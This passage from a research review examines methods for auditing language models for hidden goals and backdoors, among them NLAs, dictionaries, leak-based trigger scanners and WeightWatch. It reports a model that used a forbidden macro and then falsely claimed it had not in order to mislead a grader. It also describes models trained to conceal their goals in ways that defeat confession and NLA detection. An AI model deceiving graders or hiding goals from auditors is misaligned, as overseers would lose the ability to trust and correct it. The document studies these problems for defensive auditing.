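*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes an investigator agent that can talk to the model, analyse its training data and read its features. In one example, the agent suspected from a model's features that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

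A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so the improvement does not necessarily mean that individual agents became better auditors.

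Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Semantic search finds passages in the training data by meaning, so the searcher does not need the exact words. Anthropic also warns that the success rates may be unrepresentative because it used this game both to develop the agent and to test it.

### With and without the documents

The dictionary that helped these agents was trained on the test model's training data, including the documents about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents failed with a dictionary trained on text without those documents.

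This is what the frequency argument predicts, since the documents repeat many times an idea that is rare in ordinary text.

The result also raises doubts about what the successful dictionary contributed. Suppose the model adds chocolate to a soup and the reward-model feature activates. The agent looks up the passages that activate this feature most and finds the synthetic documents, which explain the whole scheme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such a dictionary is essentially a complicated "semantic search" interface for retrieving incriminating data.

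That may understate the dictionary's value a little. Ordinary search needs a query, and an auditor who has noticed only that the model adds chocolate to recipes might well search for chocolate. The dictionary can connect this odd behaviour to documents that seem to have nothing to do with cooking. Nobody had to pick out those documents beforehand, because training the dictionary on the model's own data was enough. An outside auditor, unlike a developer, usually doesn't have that data.

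A real model's data may not contain any incriminating documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the data behind a fault might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible. A model could also work out a strategy by combining facts from many documents, none of which states it. Even with a dictionary trained on all of those documents, an auditor would find no passage that describes the strategy.

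It is unclear whether the documents mattered more for forming the feature or for labelling it. Researchers could test this by training a dictionary on data that includes the documents, then labelling its features using other text. If agents still succeeded with that dictionary, the objection that they were only searching documents would be much weaker.

### A standard dictionary on a copy of the game

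There is one hint that a dictionary can respond to this hidden goal without having been trained on the documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the test model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data.

The researchers began with the same synthetic documents. They then took prompts from an existing chat dataset, generated several answers to each, and had a classifier count how many biases each answer exploited. They trained the model to favor the answers that exploited the most. They left five biases out of this training, but the model came to exploit those more often too. This suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as specific behaviors.

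Finally, they trained the model to keep the secret. Before this training, an automated red-teamer could get it to confess. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even when the red-teamer already knew the secret or supplied the first words of the model's answer. Two less direct methods also stopped working. In the original game, having the model write the user's side of the conversation had revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely had done so in 11.4%.

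Because the model's answers revealed so little, the researchers turned to Goodfire's ready-made dictionary, which the AuditBench study also used and which was not trained on the documents. They ran the altered model on all the prompts from its preference training, added up each feature's activation on the token that opens the assistant's reply, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

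One of these, feature 30277, was active when the model exploited a bias by inserting a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal places, recommending films or urging the user to vote. These habits have little in common except that they came from the documents. The feature was also active on the documents, including mentions of the Oxford study.

This is encouraging, but an auditor could easily have passed over the feature. In the original model, the chat-log text it responded to was mainly scientific and technical, such as chemistry terms, with some discussion of machine learning and AI. Its label would probably have been something like "chemistry and technology". The feature seems to have taken on a new role during the later training, as many refusal features did in the work of Galichin and colleagues.

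The auditor might not have needed the preference-training prompts, since these came from an ordinary chat collection and other everyday requests might have worked. Recognising the feature would have been harder without the list of biases. The researchers knew the list, so they could see that populations, decimals and films belonged together. An auditor without it would have to notice that a supposed chemistry feature kept activating in odd places, then guess why. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game on their copy, and they say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team uncover the goal.

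### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replace the dictionary's fixed list of features with ordinary English. An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study, a describing copy (the activation verbalizer) and a rebuilding copy (the activation reconstructor). Each training step works as follows:

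1. The researchers run some text through an unaltered copy of the model and take an activation x at one layer for one token.
2. They insert x into a fixed prompt for the describing copy, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. This copy writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
3. The rebuilding copy, which has only the layers up to the one that produced x, reads z and outputs its estimate x̂.
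4. The squared difference between x and x̂ serves as the error for both copies.

The training objective is therefore

L = average over x and z of ‖x − x̂(z)‖²

The rebuilding copy learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring x̂ closer to x. The describing copy learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is discrete words and the error doesn't directly indicate how to change them. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to a smaller error.

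This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompted to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also penalise the describing copy for drifting too far from its initial style. After this first stage, the NLA explains about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

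Unlike a dictionary, an NLA doesn't make rare concepts compete for a limited number of entries. The model copy that writes its descriptions starts with everything the original model learned, so it can use a phrase that never appeared in the NLA's training text. But the training objective is an average over that text, so poor descriptions of rare concepts have little effect on it.

### The audit, with and without training data

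For the game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an NLA and a dictionary on generic text without the synthetic documents. They first tested the NLA on nine prompts, some generic, such as "What is your hidden goal?", and others inviting one of the odd behaviours, such as a request for a three-ingredient omelette recipe. The NLA's descriptions mentioned reward-model biases more often as its training progressed, and sometimes named the Oxford study. This happened even on generic prompts, so signs of the hidden goal appeared without a prompt designed to bring them out.

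They then gave the game to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the original study. The agent could prompt the test model in every run, and the researchers varied its other tools. The table shows the success rates, with the figures for agents without training data taken from Anthropic's summary and the other comparisons from the paper.

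| Training data the agent could search | No dictionary or NLA | With the dictionary | With the NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Under 3% | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| First-stage data only, which included the documents | Did well | No reliable gain | No gain |
| Data from both stages | Worse than with first-stage data only | No reliable gain | Better than search alone |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to show an odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in a recipe. It then ran the NLA across the reply and found descriptions of the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar. The dictionary had a feature for chocolate in recipes, a common subject in generic text, but none for reward-model bias.

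So the agents could succeed without the documents, but usually didn't. At a success rate of 13%, an auditor would need 17 independent runs for a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, and would then have to work out which answer was correct. The July 2025 agent had almost the same success rate, 13%, but the two rates are not comparable because that experiment used a different auditing model and different software around it.

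The runs with training data show that having the documents is not enough either. Agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the incriminating Oxford documents almost immediately. The NLA was almost a distraction in these runs. Agents that could also search the second-stage data did worse, even though the same documents were still available, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to come from the second stage and spent most of their effort there.

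Plain search also succeeded partly because the search term was easy to guess. Anyone who knows how developers train chat models might search for "reward model". A hidden goal on an unexpected subject would be harder to find this way, and a good description of the model's activations could be most useful in such cases.

### The documents were still in the weights

The NLA's training text contained no synthetic documents, but both copies started from a model that had been trained on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the starting weights therefore carried implicit knowledge of the documents. They interpret the result as the NLA drawing out information already in the test model.

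This would be legitimate in a real audit, because an auditor who has a model's weights can start an NLA from them without knowing what the model has learned. Using an NLA therefore takes less foreknowledge than training a dictionary on the right documents. But starting from the model's weights makes the result harder to interpret. When the describing copy writes "known reward model biases", the idea may come from the activation it was given, or from its own memory of the documents, prompted by an activation that contains little more than information about chocolate and soup. Either would give the auditor a valuable lead, but only the first is evidence that the model was representing reward-model biases at that moment.

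An experiment with other test models helps separate these explanations. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, took NLAs trained on four ordinary open models and applied them, without further training, to copies of those models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The model writing the descriptions had therefore never learned the secret, but across 12 altered models, its descriptions still named the word at 14–27% of token positions.

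The researchers also compared models at positions where the text was identical. The descriptions included the model's own secret word at 12–25% of these positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, a difference that must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar control for descriptions of the difference between two models' activations. For most models, the secret word appeared considerably more often in the model's own descriptions than in other models' descriptions.

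An NLA can therefore reveal a secret even if its describing copy has not learned that it is a secret. However, the secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow", which every language model has learned. A describing copy that had never encountered the invented Oxford paper probably could not name it, though it might still write something about rewards or bias. Running the game with an NLA started from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 would show how much of the 12–15% depends on the starting weights.

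*NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* reports a less favourable result. It tested a released NLA on AuditBench's models, using a classifier to identify the hidden behaviours from the NLA's descriptions. With one way of choosing which tokens to describe, the score on single-turn conversations was 0.40 for models not trained against confessing, 0.31 for models trained on example conversations to keep the secret, and zero for models trained to keep it with a preference method called KTO. In a multi-turn test, KTO lowered the score less, from about 0.18 to 0.08.

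These results are rough because each model had only five runs and the classifier already had the list of possible behaviours. The NLA was also used only to produce text for the classifier, whereas an agent could have used it to choose its next question. Still, the results suggest that some training against confession also hides a behaviour from an NLA. The success in the reward-model game may therefore not extend to models that have learned to conceal their goals in other ways.

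### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the successful NLA at a layer just before the model's midpoint. They chose this layer because earlier research on the same test model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

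Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the later position for the NLAs in their general evaluations of three Claude models. An auditor who followed that practice would have seen the symptoms and missed the cause. The auditors did not need the documents, but it helped them to know where someone had already found the answer.

An auditor may be able to avoid choosing a layer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found the same sensitivity to layers in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For six models with secret words, an NLA trained on one layer named the word more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer. They then trained a version that reads 28 layers at once. It did better on those six models and about as well as the original, or better, on the other evaluations. They did not test whether it would find the hidden goal in the reward-model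 game.

The length of training could be harder to choose, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer has no obvious way to tell when to stop. Bazzani and Mossing found that every evaluation improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but some later declined while the reconstruction kept improving. Those that declined included tests of whether the descriptions revealed the period in which a book was written and whether they mentioned a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem. They suggest that details useful to an auditor may give way to others more useful for rebuilding the activation. If so, an NLA has a version of the dictionary's problem, because its objective gives no special weight to what an auditor needs. In the reward-model game, mentions of the hidden goal also rose sharply about halfway through training and then fell back, which Fraser-Taliente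 and colleagues could not explain.

The auditor must also choose which tokens to describe. An NLA for a Claude model generates around 500 tokens for every activation, so describing a whole transcript becomes impractical once it exceeds roughly 10,000 tokens. The chat format seems to be a good guide. In the reward-model game, the revealing descriptions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's reply. Torrielli and colleagues ranked positions using the structure of the conversation. On three of four datasets, describing only the top 5% retained about 96% of the success rate from describing them all. They derived the ranking from descriptions already marked as relevant to the threat, which required some foreknowledge, but an auditor could start with the chat markers without knowing what the danger is.

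### Can an auditor believe the description?

NLAs invent details. One NLA described a poetry prompt as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than its claims about specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several tokens. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them by other means.

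Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims with a short final phase of training, in which another language model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method works for claims that someone can check against the text, but statements about the model's motive, which auditors care about most, are harder to check.

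Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the objective itself, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The rebuilding copy may need only the first part. The second part could then be false without increasing the error, as long as its wording didn't move the estimate away from the right activation.

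In the game, "chocolate in a recipe" might therefore be enough to rebuild an activation, with "known reward model biases" adding little. The second phrase probably added something, because mentions of reward-model bias generally became more common as training reduced the error, and they also appeared on generic prompts. But even if a phrase improves the reconstruction, this shows only that the model's activation resembles the one that the rebuilding copy associates with that phrase. That would be reasonable evidence that the model represents reward-model bias. To show that this representation causes the chocolate, an auditor would have to change it and see whether the chocolate disappears.

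Šekrst and Geld also point out that a production model has no implanted goal to check a description against. Their objection is strongest when the auditor has no training data. A developer can use the NLA's description as a query and search the data for "reward model biases". In this game the search would find the Oxford documents, confirming that the model had learned about the biases. This probably helps explain why NLAs improved the success rate when agents could search the data from both stages. The NLAs mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

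The grading method makes the problem of belief more important. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports using rules adapted from the July 2025 study. The original rules gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals, so the researchers added a clause crediting such evidence. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rules until the automatic grades agreed with theirs, and then used the rules unchanged for all runs. The change is reasonable, because the old rules favoured agents that found documents, and the new ones also applied to agents with a dictionary. But it means that an agent without training data could succeed by reporting that the model's activations represent its behaviour as reward-model bias, without independently confirming it.

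A success rate on one guilty model also doesn't show how often an agent would accuse an innocent one. NLAs produce some false claims, and "reward model" is a natural phrase for a language model to use when describing another's odd habits. Having the same agents audit an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5, or one trained to add chocolate for some unrelated reason, would show how far to trust an accusation.

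### A goal with a name

Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. One reason for caution is that the test model had learned from documents that explained its hidden goal. These documents named and listed the biases and described them as a known phenomenon. An NLA could therefore find a ready-made phrase for the motive, even though the NLA's own training text did not contain one.

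A model that learned to exploit its reward model through trial and error might have no such phrase. Its activations might contain only habits that earned high scores, or a strategy that the describing copy could not describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar possibility for hidden triggers, which a model may be unable to describe even when other methods can detect them.

The game's rules do not cover this case, because an agent wins only by showing that the model encodes knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon. AuditBench's models trained only on conversations come closer to this case, and they were harder to audit than those trained on documents.

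## Can the text be chosen without first naming the danger?

An auditor with no theory of the danger can still choose text by where it comes from, or by something unusual about it.

### Broad mixtures and user traffic

One option is to train the dictionary on a mix of many kinds of text. If the mix contains equal amounts of ten kinds, a concept that appears in only one of them is ten times rarer in the mix than in that kind alone. This dilution does less harm than leaving out the kind of text that contains the concept. But mixing doesn't help when a concept is rare in every kind of text.

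With logged user traffic, the auditor doesn't have to guess how people use a model. A situation that arises once per million conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of a million. One appearance could be enough if the auditor uses the traffic as audit prompts and notices the odd reply, but a dictionary needs far more examples than that to learn from.

Traffic is also less likely to make a model suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this for Claude Opus 4.6 with NLAs, which describe activations in words. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript's responses and flagged the transcript if any description showed awareness of a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7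 of those 10 the model's responses never expressed suspicion. A fault that disappears when the model suspects a test is therefore more likely to appear in traffic.

However, traffic contains only situations that users have already created. It won't show how a model behaves with powers that nobody has yet given it, or after a phrase that only an attacker knows. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) makes use of this limit. Its method uses about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and assumes that they almost never contain a phrase or other trigger that switches on a hidden behaviour (a backdoor). The assumption is reasonable, because a backdoor that ordinary users kept setting off would soon be noticed.

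### Text that the model writes itself

Another option is to let the model supply the text. Google did this in part for its Gemma 3 chat model dictionaries, using people's prompts and the model's own replies. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each model only a start-of-text marker, let it write roughly 100 million tokens, and trained a dictionary on its activations on that text. They hoped to avoid features that reflect unfamiliar text more than the model itself.

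The researchers trained each dictionary twice from different random starting points and checked how many features appeared both times. For Pythia 2.8B, a small open model without chat training, 29% of features reappeared with the model's own text, against 13–22% with three collections of instructions and answers. But ordinary web text was usually better still. The Pile gave more reproducible features than the model's own text in all five models compared.

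Dictionaries trained on the model's own text did better on two other measures. Cho and colleagues call a feature "fake" if it is active on more than a tenth of random token sequences. For five of seven models, these dictionaries had fewer fake features than dictionaries trained on web text. Classifiers that used the own-text dictionaries were also the most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons, though the tasks were ordinary ones, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

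None of this shows that the method finds hidden behaviours. The researchers studied only models without chat training and did not examine individual features. The method may also help little with rare concepts, because a model that has learned how often a concept occurs will write about it roughly that often. The samples also tended to start in the same few ways, and those from Gemma 2B began with only 0.4% of the tokens in its vocabulary. Cho and colleagues suggest choosing the first token more evenly or making the sampling more random. Either change would add variety but wouldn't steer the text towards a hidden behaviour.

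### When a model repeats what it learned

Unprompted text is more promising when the model has memorised the documents that taught it the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the researchers who built the original reward-model test model put a tag in front of each synthetic document to stop the model from revealing its goal when sampled from an empty prompt. A model trained this way learns to write such documents after the tag, which an outside auditor wouldn't know to supply. Unprompted samples can expose training documents, but a small change in training may prevent this.

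In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of leak into a scanner for backdoors. They gave each model only the markers that come before a user's message and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The models often reproduced whole examples from the data used to train the backdoor, including the trigger. Twelve copies of a small Microsoft model reproduced the backdoor examples more accurately than the harmless ones in the same data. One likely reason is that every backdoor example contained the same trigger.

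The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked text and tries them in front of simple questions. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and less like its usual answers. It also changes the model's attention, which is how it draws on earlier tokens, so that the other tokens in the prompt draw little on the trigger. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because many of the models also responded to fragments of it.

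The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are strong results for a method that starts with almost no text, but the models were fairly small (up to 14 billion parameters) and most had the same trigger.

Testing candidate strings requires more prior knowledge of the danger than finding them does. To decide whether a string had changed a model's behaviour, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score to detect fixed phrases in the output and another to detect insecure code. The invented purchasing model that favours Halden after the words "as agreed in Tromsø" might leak those words, but simple questions wouldn't produce an unfair recommendation, and neither score would detect one.

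The researchers also say that their scanner is mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that vary or depend on context. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the relevant data. A goal learned through trial and error may leave no memorised text for the model to repeat.

### Transcripts in which something odd has happened

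Auditors of real models often start from a strange transcript. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to read the model's activations through one of these conversations. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it. The user later mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

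The researchers found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently represent the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found such data.

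Nobody had to predict this fault, because the transcripts were chosen for their odd replies. The NLA's output then gave a clue about what to look for in the training data. The NLA may not have been essential, since a simple search for prompts paired with answers in a different language could have found the same examples. The fault was also a mistake in the data, with no hidden goal behind it.

NLAs helped researchers investigate another visible fault in the same model. It kept answering 48 to a problem even though its own working gave 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they traced the behaviour to its training data.

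An odd transcript can also look worse than it is. In one test of Opus 4.6, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features supported a simpler account, that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and relied more on its own result than on the tool's.

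The case from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to what auditors fear. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which run stored sets of commands, but it used one and added a line saying it had not. The NLA's output referred to a grader and described the false line as a way to mislead it, though the model's own text mentioned neither a grader nor an intent to mislead. The transcript came from training, so a dataset of user traffic would not include it. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, also reasons about being graded at a significant rate, sometimes without putting this reasoning into words.

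Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a simpler setting with Opus 4.6 to test whether thoughts about reward can change what a model does. They asked for an odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gave a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the model's view of the reward affected its answer. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

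Choosing text because it seems odd still depends on what someone counts as odd. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from the model's training and used dictionary features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. Such a system can pick out transcripts that look normal to a reader, but its designers have already named the dangers.

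Without such a system, the method finds only the causes of visible faults. Anyone who compared the line about macros with the script could see that the line was false. If a model sabotages its work without leaving an obvious mistake, or has not yet been in a situation that would make it do so, auditors have no strange transcript to start from.

### Passages that a dictionary reconstructs badly

A dictionary trained on ordinary text should reconstruct ordinary activations fairly well, so a large reconstruction error could mark a passage that contains something the dictionary has not learned. An auditor could rank millions of passages by their reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², then read the passages with the largest errors or add them to the training text. There seems to be no published test of whether this finds passages that reveal a hidden behaviour. Earlier studies that trained features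 on a dictionary's errors chose the subject of the text in advance.

A concept missing from the dictionary may add too little to the reconstruction error to stand out. Suppose an activation's squared distance from the average is 100 and the dictionary explains 75% of it, leaving an error of 25. If a passage also contains a missing concept with a squared length of 1, at right angles to the rest of the error, the error rises to only about 26. Ordinary differences between passages, such as a rare language or damaged formatting, could easily change the error by more than that.

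The closest test covers known kinds of harm. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries only on safe examples. They grouped these examples into clusters with similar features, then adjusted a copy of the dictionary to each cluster. They assigned each new example to the nearest cluster and scored it by that dictionary's error on it. They tested the score on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks, using the activation at the last token of the model's reply.

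Reconstruction error can separate harmful text from familiar safe text without using any harmful examples: the average area under the ROC curve was 0.909 for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. A standard statistical model of the raw activations, with no dictionary, reached 0.903, so the dictionary added little. A classifier trained on labelled harmful examples reached about 0.99.

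An auditor who used the score to search a large collection would also get many false alarms. A threshold that flagged 5% of the safe examples also flagged 45% to 72% of the harmful ones, depending on the model. At those rates, if one passage in a thousand were harmful, an auditor searching a million passages would find 450 to 720 of the 1,000 harmful ones, mixed with about 50,000 harmless ones.

Unfamiliar harmless text makes this worse. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text absent from training and tested a related score, based on distance from the nearest cluster. The area under the curve fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. In three models it was below 0.5, meaning the score tended to rank harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text. Adjusting the score with a few labelled examples raised the area to at least 0.96, but an auditor has no labelled examples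 of an unknown danger.

An autoencoder can also miss unusual inputs because it reconstructs them well. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that this can happen even with inputs far outside the training data. The paper covers autoencoders in general, but its result fits the finding that a dictionary trained without pictures of tench could still partly express them through other features.

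Haselhorst and colleagues had more success by using a second language model in place of a dictionary. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on the WildChat prompts. Since these prompts almost never contain the trigger, the second model should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden one. Each new prompt x then gets a score:

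s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))]

Here hₗ(x) is the suspect model's activation at layer l on the last token of the prompt, h′ₗ(x) is the second model's, and cos is their cosine similarity. A high score means the second model failed to predict the suspect's activations.

The researchers tested the score on 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to cover a broad range of ordinary requests without knowing that any backdoor existed. One suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but an auditor who read the highest-scoring prompts would have had a good clue to it.

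The text still had to include something close to the trigger, and the researchers had specifically asked for a few groups of such text. The score was also weaker on a released DeepSeek model that nobody had altered for the experiment. When the researchers looked for political censorship in that model, no relevant group reached the top ten. All the suspect models were small, with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

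A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related prompts, so Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their score to find one from ordinary text. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner works best on such triggers, provided the model has memorised them. Both methods would probably miss a secret phrase that the model recognises but never writes.

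## Can comparing model versions or reading weights replace the choice of text?

Training a model to recognise a secret phrase changes some of its weights, even if the model never writes the phrase. The weights exist whether or not the model is processing text, so an auditor can examine them before choosing any input.

Developers usually make a new model by fine-tuning an older one (the base model). Subtracting the base model's weights from the new model's leaves only what fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this difference to look for hidden behaviours when the base model is public but the fine-tuning data are not. This situation is common, and by July 2025 people had published more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B alone.

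### WeightWatch step by step

Their method, WeightWatch, works on matrices, the tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. In each layer it uses the two matrices that add new information to the activation, one from attention and one from the MLP, which processes each token separately.

1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned one: ΔW = W_post − W_base. For an incoming list of numbers a, fine-tuning has changed the matrix's output by ΔW · a.
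2. Take the singular value decomposition of the difference, ΔW = UΣVᵀ. This splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, ordered from the largest σᵢ to the smallest. (Here Σ is a matrix with the numbers σᵢ on its diagonal; uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of U and V.) Each piece detects how much of direction vᵢ is in the input, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and adds it to the output along direction uᵢ.
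3. Keep the 20 output directions uᵢ with the largest σᵢ from each matrix, which makes 40 per layer.
4. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activation on any token.
5. Flag a new input if the similarity on any of its tokens falls outside that range, then widen the range to include it.

The first three steps use no text. A trigger should show up among the top directions because of how training changes a matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if training fits a single example with a fixed input v, every step adds some vector times vᵀ to the matrix, so the total change is one piece of the form uvᵀ. Training on hundreds of examples with the same trigger should come close to this and produce one large piece.

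Take an invented case with tiny matrices. W_base has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and W_post has the rows (5, 1.7) and (3, 1.4), so ΔW has the rows (4, −0.3) and (3, 0.4). Its decomposition has two pieces:

- σ₁ = 5, u₁ = (0.8, 0.6), v₁ = (1, 0)
- σ₂ = 0.5, u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), v₂ = (0, 1)

The first is ten times as large, so the auditor keeps u₁. Suppose that on ordinary chats the activations have cosine similarities with u₁ between −0.2 and 0.3. A new activation of (1, −1) has a similarity of 0.14 and passes. An activation of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.96 and triggers an alarm.

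False alarms become rarer as the method processes more text. If a new input comes from the same source as the n − 1 before it, each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest similarity with a given direction, and equally likely to have the lowest, so the new input falls outside the earlier range with probability 2/n. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. This guarantee no longer holds if people start using the model differently.

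### The case for avoiding activation data

Zhong and Ragunathan illustrate the weakness of activation methods with a public test model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They recorded the model's activations just before its reply to 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones with similar wording. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

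When they added triggered versions of all 313 harmful prompts, a third of the data contained the trigger, and the first two directions separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. When they added only 10, 1.6% of the data contained the trigger, and the first two directions no longer separated the two groups. Even 1.6% is far more than an auditor could expect to find in real traffic.

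The researchers didn't train a dictionary on this model. But PCA, like a dictionary, fits an average over the data it receives, so a rare trigger has little influence on either. They also cite a benchmark on which a dictionary's F1 score for detecting concepts fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when only 1% of the examples contained the concept. That is weaker evidence, because any imperfect detector's precision, and therefore its F1, falls when the concept becomes rare.

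One direction from the weight difference cleanly separated the triggered prompts from the others, whether the request was harmful or harmless. An auditor would not know which of the roughly one thousand directions to check, so WeightWatch monitors them all.

### How often it raises the alarm

The main tests covered nine combinations of trigger type and training method. WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of the conversations that used a trigger in eight of them, but only 67% in the ninth. The paper's summary nevertheless gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine. WeightWatch raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations in every combination.

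Any of three words triggered the backdoor in that model, including "2024" and "OpenAI". The researchers blame the low score on these words appearing in the ordinary chats, which would have widened the normal range. They retrained the model with three made-up trigger words and describe the result as much better. The share of prompts flagged before the model replied rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words can't be the whole explanation for the low score, although the retrained model was also somewhat incoherent.

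WeightWatch's use of separate directions seems to matter. A simpler method flags an input if the fine-tuned model's activation is unusually far from the base model's, regardless of direction. On five models with poisoned training, it caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% on each. Safety training had also changed the activations, and the total distance could not separate that change from the backdoor's. On one model, the simpler method flagged 72% of harmful prompts without the trigger and only 12% of those with it.

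WeightWatch did less well on broader changes. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject, and checked whether questions about that subject raised an alarm. WeightWatch flagged 91% of conversations for a model meant to forget Harry Potter, 95% for one trained against harmful content in general, and 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

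### Where WeightWatch still depends on text

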